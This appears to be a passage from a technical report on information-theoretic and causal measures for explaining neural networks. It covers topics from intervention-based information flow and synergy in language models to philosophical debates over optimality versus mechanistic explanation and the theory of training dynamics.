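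Some recent work on language models uses the model's own output step as the decoder. That step normally turns only the last layer's state into scores for the next token, but researchers can also apply it to earlier layers. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) does this to track how easily an answer given in the prompt can be read from the model's state at each layer. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares the output step with a newly trained linear probe at each layer. If the probe recovers more about the next token, the layer has information that is not yet in a form the output step can read. The paper calls what the output step recovers "used information", which is too strong for an intermediate layer because the model normally passes that layer's state through further layers first. Those layers may convert some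 of the unread information into a form the output step can read, and discard some of the rest.

### Information under intervention

The other repair keeps Shannon's formula but has the researcher set the first variable instead of observing it. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) used this in *Measuring Causal Specificity* to measure how finely a cause controls its effect, which they call causal specificity. A light switch that someone sets to on or off equally often gives 1 bit of control over the brightness. A dimmer with 16 equally likely levels gives 4 bits. They applied the measure to DNA and other factors in the production of mRNA, and showed that causal specificity has no definite value until one chooses how often the cause takes each setting.

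Bourrat (2019), in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, objects that "causal specificity" covers at least two ideas and that this kind of measure captures only one. For example, a dimmer with 32 positions, two for each brightness, also gives 4 bits, though its settings no longer match its effects one to one.

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, had already defined a similar measure for networks of variables. The *information flow* from X to Y is

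I(X→Y) = Σ p(x) Σ p(y|do(x)) log₂ [p(y|do(x)) / p*(y)],

where do(x) means that someone sets X to x, and p*(y) is the average of p(y|do(x)) over the settings. If two units copy the same random bit, their mutual information is 1 bit, but the flow between them is zero because setting one leaves the other unchanged.

In the earlier two-unit network, where the output copies the first unit and ignores the second, the first unit has 1 bit of ordinary mutual information with the output and the second has 0.531 bits. If we set each unit at random, the flow to the output is 1 bit from the first and 0 from the second, even if the two units always agree when we don't set them.

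Ay and Polani also describe two mechanisms that both use X but can't be distinguished by observation, because X and Y normally agree and the output Z matches them. In the first, Z always copies X. In the second, Z copies X only if X and Y agree, and is otherwise set by a coin toss. When an intervention holds Y fixed, the flow from X to Z is 1 bit in the first mechanism and 0.31 bits in the second.

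Information flow depends heavily on what the researcher holds fixed. If the output is the exclusive-or of two units that are each a fair coin toss, the flow from either unit is zero when we leave the other random and 1 bit when we hold the other fixed. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) argues that information flow and several other measures fail reasonable requirements even in networks of three variables or fewer. It proposes corrupting a single connection and measuring how much the overall distribution changes.

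All these measures give the strength of an influence but not its content. An output that copies a unit's value and an output that reverses it both receive 1 bit from the unit.

### Effective information in deep networks

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, applied a causal measure called *effective information* to whole layers. They set all of a layer's units to random values, independently and evenly across their range, and computed the mutual information between that layer and the next. They argued that a theory of generalisation should look at what stays the same across datasets, because generalisation concerns data the network hasn't seen, whereas the information bottleneck's measurements change with the input data.

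Marrow and colleagues split effective information into two parts, *sensitivity* minus *degeneracy*. Sensitivity is the sum of what each connection would transmit on its own, and degeneracy is what is lost because several connections converge on the same unit. For a single connection to a sigmoid unit, effective information peaks at a weight of about 2.7. Smaller weights transmit too little of the variation, and larger ones push most outputs close to 0 or 1. The researchers conclude that the largest weights may not have the most causal influence. But effective information falls at large weights because the activity is sorted into bins, as it was for the tanh units in the debate about compression.

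They tracked effective information during training in two very small networks. One classified iris flowers from four measurements, and the other classified images of five of the ten handwritten digits, shrunk to 25 pixels. Effective information changed most when the loss was falling fastest and stayed roughly flat while the networks were overfitting. When they added unnecessary layers to the digit network, the sensitivity and degeneracy of those layers hardly changed.

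The first finding is not very surprising, because effective information depends on the weights, which tend to change most when the network is learning fastest. The last finding counts against the hope that effective information explains generalisation. If performance on new data gets worse relative to the training data while the measure stays the same, something else must account for the difference. Random settings also put a layer into combinations of activity that real inputs may never produce, so the measure describes what a layer could transmit more than what it transmits in use.

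It also takes a great deal of computation. Marrow and colleagues needed ten million random settings for layers of about six units. With eight bins per unit, six units have 262,144 possible joint states. With eight bins for each of the 4,096 numbers in one state of Llama-3.1-8B, the number of possible joint states has about 3,700 digits.

### Synergy in language models

The exclusive-or case, where neither unit alone gives any information and the pair gives 1 bit, is an example of *synergy*. More generally, *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) divides the information that two sources have about a target into what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what both provide (redundancy), and what they provide only in combination (synergy). According to *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*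 (2026), setting the sources independently at random removes the redundancy, so any information beyond the separate contributions is synergy. A researcher could then draw a map with ordinary arrows for single causes and joint arrows for combinations, which comes closer to describing a mechanism than one number per layer does.

Results for language models so far come mostly from recorded activity. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) reports that in several families of models, the middle layers are mostly synergistic and the early and late layers mostly redundant, which resembles a pattern in the human brain. This shows where a model combines information, but not what it computes from it. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) explains that a full decomposition over all of a model's parts is infeasible, so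 researchers decompose the information for each pair of attention heads and then rank the heads. This can miss a lot of the information that three or more heads carry jointly. For example, if an answer were the exclusive-or of three random bits, each in a different head, no two of those heads would have any information about it.

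## Whether showing that a network is optimal explains it

Some philosophers accept premise 3, that explaining a behaviour means saying what would change it, and argue that principles like infomax meet this requirement. When Linsker asked "Why does this happen?" about his simulated cells, he already knew how their connections grew. He wanted an *optimality explanation*, which even a complete list of mechanisms doesn't supply. Such an explanation accounts for a feature of a system by showing that it is the best solution to some stated problem.

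Chirimuuta (2014) defends this view for neuroscience in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*. She distinguishes models of what neurons do, models of how they do it, and models of why they are organised that way. A biologist can likewise explain how hormones make adult men and women differ in build without explaining what the difference is for.

### Contrast normalisation

Chirimuuta's main example concerns cells in the primary visual cortex that respond to bars at a particular angle. In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel explained these cells by the way they add up their inputs from an earlier stage. But when an experimenter lays a horizontal bar over the vertical bar that a cell prefers, the cell's response falls considerably, which simple addition can't explain. In 1992 David Heeger proposed that the activity of nearby cells divides each cell's response:

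response of cell i = E_i / (σ² + Σ_j E_j).

E_i is the input that drives the cell, the sum covers the local population, and σ² is a constant that controls how soon the response levels off. Suppose σ² is 10 and a vertical bar drives only one cell, with a strength of 10. The cell's response is 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. If a horizontal bar is added and drives a neighbour with a strength of 10, the first cell's response falls to 10/(10 + 10 + 10), or 0.33, although its own input is the same.

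In 1994 Heeger and Matteo Carandini suggested a biological mechanism for this *normalisation*. The mechanism implied that blocking the inhibitory chemical GABA would abolish normalisation, but later measurements showed that it didn't. Meanwhile, researchers found that the same equation fitted the fly's sense of smell, the retina, the auditory cortex and visual attention, and that different systems did the division by different physical means. By 2012 Carandini and Heeger were calling normalisation a "canonical neural computation", a standard operation that many different circuits perform.

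Chirimuuta argues that more biological detail would only hide what these systems have in common. To explain why a system normalises, we should look at what it gains. One benefit is that a cell stays selective at high contrast. Suppose a high-contrast bar at the cell's preferred angle drives it with a strength of 100 and a tilted bar drives it with 50, but the cell can't respond above 40. Without normalisation, it responds at 40 to both. If the two bars drive the whole population equally, normalisation divides both drives by the same amount, which can bring both responses within range and keep one twice as large as the other. Normalisation can also reduce redundancy, as Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli showed in 2001 in simulations of early vision and hearing.

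These explanations also imply what would happen if things were different. If the visual cortex had to encode only where things are, and not how fine their patterns are, we would expect its cells to respond to areas of a different shape. The best form of normalisation depends on the statistics of images, and Chirimuuta cites evidence that the brain's version adapts to recent input. On the view of causation behind premise 3, having such implications makes these explanations causal, even though they leave out the mechanism.

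In 2018 Chirimuuta added that some efficient coding explanations aren't causal, because they depend on mathematical facts that no experiment could change. Linsker's water-filling solution seems to be an example. It gives the best division of gain for each amount of noise, and that relation stays the same however an engineer changes the noise in a layer.

### The mechanists' replies

David Kaplan, whose view Chirimuuta was criticising, holds that a model in computational neuroscience explains something to the extent that its variables correspond to parts of the mechanism and its equations to causal relations among them. By this standard, Heeger's equation looks like a *mechanism sketch*, because the sum in the denominator represents inhibition but doesn't specify how the cells inhibit one another. Later research can fill in the missing details. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described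 the nerve impulse using changes in how easily ions cross the cell membrane, but researchers didn't learn how channels in the membrane produce those changes until the 1970s.

Mechanists can also reply that a cell doesn't acquire a response curve because that curve is the best one; evolution, development or learning has to shape it. Chirimuuta accepts that some process must tend to improve the code, but leaves the details of that process out of the explanation. This is a serious omission, because a cell could match the infomax prediction even if the process that shaped it favoured something else, such as saving energy.

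The variety of mechanisms is a weaker argument against mechanists. *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* rejects the inference that because mechanisms vary, modelling them has little explanatory value. A fly's circuit still explains how the fly normalises, even if a monkey normalises in a different way.

Wajnerman Paz (2017), in *Pluralistic Mechanism*, argues that efficient coding doesn't explain why normalisation is so widespread either. Carandini and Heeger list at least six purposes for it:

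- making the retina sensitive to small changes over a huge range of light levels;
- letting a fly recognise an odour at any concentration;
- helping to decode the direction of motion from many cells;
- making stimuli easier for a linear classifier to tell apart;
- selecting the strongest of several competing signals;
- reducing redundancy.

If the variety of circuits that perform normalisation rules out a single mechanistic explanation, the variety of purposes it serves should also rule out a single efficient coding explanation. A defender of efficient coding could reply that normalisation is common because it is useful for many purposes. This may be true, but it is less specific than the claim that one informational problem has one optimal solution.

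Wajnerman Paz thinks both kinds of explanation work for normalisation in a single brain area. He argues that Heeger's equation is more than a sketch because it leaves out only details that don't affect the suppression. He also argues that every optimality explanation in neuroscience has a mechanistic part, since researchers must show that the system uses the optimal strategy.

One of his examples is David Attwell and Simon Laughlin's calculation of how a group of cells can represent 100 conditions using the least energy. If one cell stands for each condition, the group needs 100 cells. If each condition corresponds to a pair of active cells, 15 cells are enough, because they form 105 pairs. Maintaining fewer cells takes less energy, but activity also takes energy, and more at higher firing rates. The table gives the total energy used, taking the energy used by one resting cell as 1.

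| Active cells | Total cells | Cost at 0.62 spikes per second | Cost at 4 per second | Cost at 40 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 106.4 | 164 |
| 2 | 15 | 17 | 27.8 | 143 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 | 29.2 | 202 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 34.6 | 265 |

At the lowest rate the best code has three or four active cells, and at higher rates it has two. This shows how the best code would change if the animal needed faster signals, but we would have to record from the cells to find out which code they use. Wajnerman Paz counts the results of such recordings as mechanistic explanations. That seems too generous, because the methods he cites, decoding and mutual information, can show what information a group of cells carries without showing what later cells use.

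Fuentes (2023), in *Efficient Mechanisms*, combines the two views and proposes that a full explanation covers both how a mechanism carries out its function and why it does so in that way. Fuentes takes a function to be a regular contribution to an organism's goals, such as survival, and calls the function *efficient* if the mechanism makes that contribution through an optimal trade-off between performance and resources. This standard excludes by-products, such as the heat a laptop reliably produces.

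A trained layer might preserve a lot of information about its input as a by-product rather than a function, much as a laptop produces heat. To show that preserving this information explains the layer's design, we need evidence that it contributed to the goal and that the process that shaped the layer favoured it for that reason.

### Räz on statistical explanation

The philosopher Tim Räz defends a more modest use of information theory in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance* (2022). He starts from Wesley Salmon's early theory that we explain an outcome by dividing cases according to every factor that affects its probability. To explain why a patient recovered from an infection, we might divide patients by whether they took penicillin and whether their bacteria were resistant to it. We stop when no further division would change the probability of recovery, and we don't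 divide patients by hair colour, because it doesn't affect recovery.

Räz proved that such a division is equivalent to a *minimal sufficient statistic*, a summary of the input that keeps all the information about the target and as little else as possible. The information bottleneck generalises this by also allowing summaries that lose some information about the target in order to discard more information about the input. In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task, for example, the minimal sufficient statistic sorts the input patterns by their label probabilities. If deep networks implicitly solve the bottleneck problem, as the bottleneck theory holds, they find approximately the divisions that Salmon's theory requires. Räz concludes that the bottleneck provides a kind of statistical explanation that is general and mathematical but "subcausal", meaning that he doesn't present it as a description of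 causes.

This is a reasonable account of a good summary of the input, but it doesn't show that a particular layer computes one. Most hidden layers keep different inputs distinct, and the evidence that they compress is mixed. The output layer is a better candidate. If a network's predicted probabilities were perfectly accurate, it would give two inputs the same output exactly when they had the same label probabilities, so its output would be a minimal sufficient statistic. But this would be true of every perfect predictor, so it can't explain how their internal workings differ. Salmon later decided that statistical relevance wasn't enough and that explanations should describe causes.

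### Brette on codes and observers

In *What is computational neuroscience?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette raises a more basic objection to talk of neural codes. When researchers say that neural activity Y encodes a stimulus X, they rely on a correlation that only an outside observer can see, because the rest of the brain receives Y but not X. If another stimulus had produced the same activity, the animal couldn't have discovered this from the activity itself. So the correlation alone doesn't give the animal any information about X.

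Brette also thinks that describing neural activity as a code treats a process as a thing. In the genetic code, nucleotide triplets correspond to amino acids, and both are stable molecules. A spike count, however, is only an experimenter's measurement of ongoing activity, and other neurons don't receive the completed count.

Brette's objection about processes is much weaker for the artificial networks in this report. He contrasts brains with deep networks, which he describes as algorithmic. A layer's activity is a definite list of numbers, and the next layer receives exactly those numbers. His objection about observers still applies, because a researcher who computes I(X;Z) has both the photographs and the activity, while the later layers have only the activity.

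Training provides a partial answer. When a network mislabels a photograph of a cat, the learning rule adjusts the weights in its later layers. Over many examples, those layers come to respond to each activity pattern in a way that suits the photographs that usually cause it. The correlation between photographs and activity therefore does affect the network, but only through the errors and the learning rule, so an explanation of the weights has to include training.

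### Testing infomax by retraining

Chirimuuta left the optimising process unspecified for brains, but researchers can specify it for artificial networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers know a network's architecture, data, objective and learning rule, and can record every weight at every step. If infomax explains why a trained network has its weights, training must favour weights that transmit more information, and retraining on altered data must change the weights as infomax predicts.

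Training can't favour some weights over others because of the amount of information they preserve if that amount is the same for all weights. This rules out infomax as an explanation of Tschannen and colleagues' invertible encoders, whose features improved while the amount of information stayed constant. It also rules out explaining a language model's weights by the information its states carry about the whole prompt, because in theory the states already carry all of it before training. Log loss does favour information about the *target* that the final layers can use, so an explanation based on that information passes the first part of the test.

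The earlier linear layer, whose three input components have variances of 4, 1 and 0.25, illustrates the second part. With noise of variance 1 and a total squared gain of 3, infomax predicts squared gains of 1.875, 1.125 and 0. If we retrain the layer on data in which the weakest component has a variance of 1, the predicted squared gains become 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75. A layer that maximised total output variance would give all its gain to the strongest component both times, so the experiment could distinguish the two objectives.

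We could also keep the inputs the same and change the labels. Linsker's formula doesn't contain the labels, so infomax predicts no change. But if the new labels depend only on the weakest component, a network that learns to predict them has to use that component, even though an infomax layer would discard it.

Ravichander and colleagues' experiment on tense was close to a retraining test. The networks still encoded tense when every training sentence was in the past tense. Tense then had no variation to preserve and was useless for the task, so neither infomax nor usefulness explains why the networks encoded it.

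Passing both parts of the test would still leave some things unexplained. Infomax can explain why Linsker's layer ignores a weak component, but not why a particular unit mixes the two strong ones, because rotating the layer's outputs preserves the information. Optimality also does little to explain mistakes. If a network labels a cat as a dog, its answer isn't optimal, and we need to know what went wrong in the calculation or what was missing from the training data.

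In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, which discusses deep networks as models of the brain, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask simply whether a model explains. Two scientists who want to explain different things can disagree about that and both be right, and a model can provide part of an explanation. Likewise, an infomax model that passed the retraining test would partly explain why a network has its weights, even if it couldn't explain any of the network's individual answers.

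### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues propose that a theory of training, which they call *learning mechanics*, will better explain learned weights. They want it to predict measurable averages, such as how fast the loss falls, from the data, architecture and learning rule.

Their examples include *deep linear networks*, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear curves. Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved a case of these in 2014. To see how it works, take a network with one input component and two weights in a row, a and b, so that it multiplies the input by ab. Suppose the correct multiplier is s, and that training minimises ½(s − ab)². If the weights start out equal and training takes very small steps, the product u = ab changes at the rate

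du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The product grows slowly while it is small, then quickly, and levels off at s. If u starts at 0.01, a component with s = 4 is half learned at time 0.75, while one with s = 1 is half learned at time 2.3. A larger network learns each component separately in this way if its starting weights are suitable and its inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. If we stop training at time 1.5, the network has almost completely learned the stronger component but only 17% of the weaker one.

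An account based only on the optimum would miss the order in which the network learns the two components, because the best final network learns both fully. Infomax doesn't determine the order either, because the two inputs vary equally and differ only in how strongly they relate to the target. The equation shows what would happen with different data, which is the kind of question Chirimuuta wants answered, and describes the process that produces the result.

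Simon and colleagues see their programme as compatible with information theory. They think learning is probably a form of compression in some sense, but that the theory still has to explain how architecture and training produce the compression and what makes it succeed or fail.

They expect learning mechanics to work alongside mechanistic interpretability, as physics does with biology. Interpretability researchers find mechanisms in trained networks, and a theory of training could explain why those mechanisms form. For example, the circles in the networks that learned modular addition have already prompted mathematical work on why such networks learn waves. Learning mechanics could in turn help establish when common assumptions in interpretability hold, such as the assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activity.

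The theory already has some practical uses. Engineers can find a good *learning rate*, which sets the size of each training step, on a narrow transformer and use it for a much wider one, provided they scale the network by rules that theorists derived from studying infinitely wide networks. But the settings that theorists can solve are mostly much simpler than a language model. Deep linear networks can compute only linear functions of their input. Another well-understood approach, which treats a network as linear in its weights, leaves out most of the change in its internal features during training. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no general theory yet covers networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights, and that a theory of training would be too low-level to explain on its own what a network's features mean.
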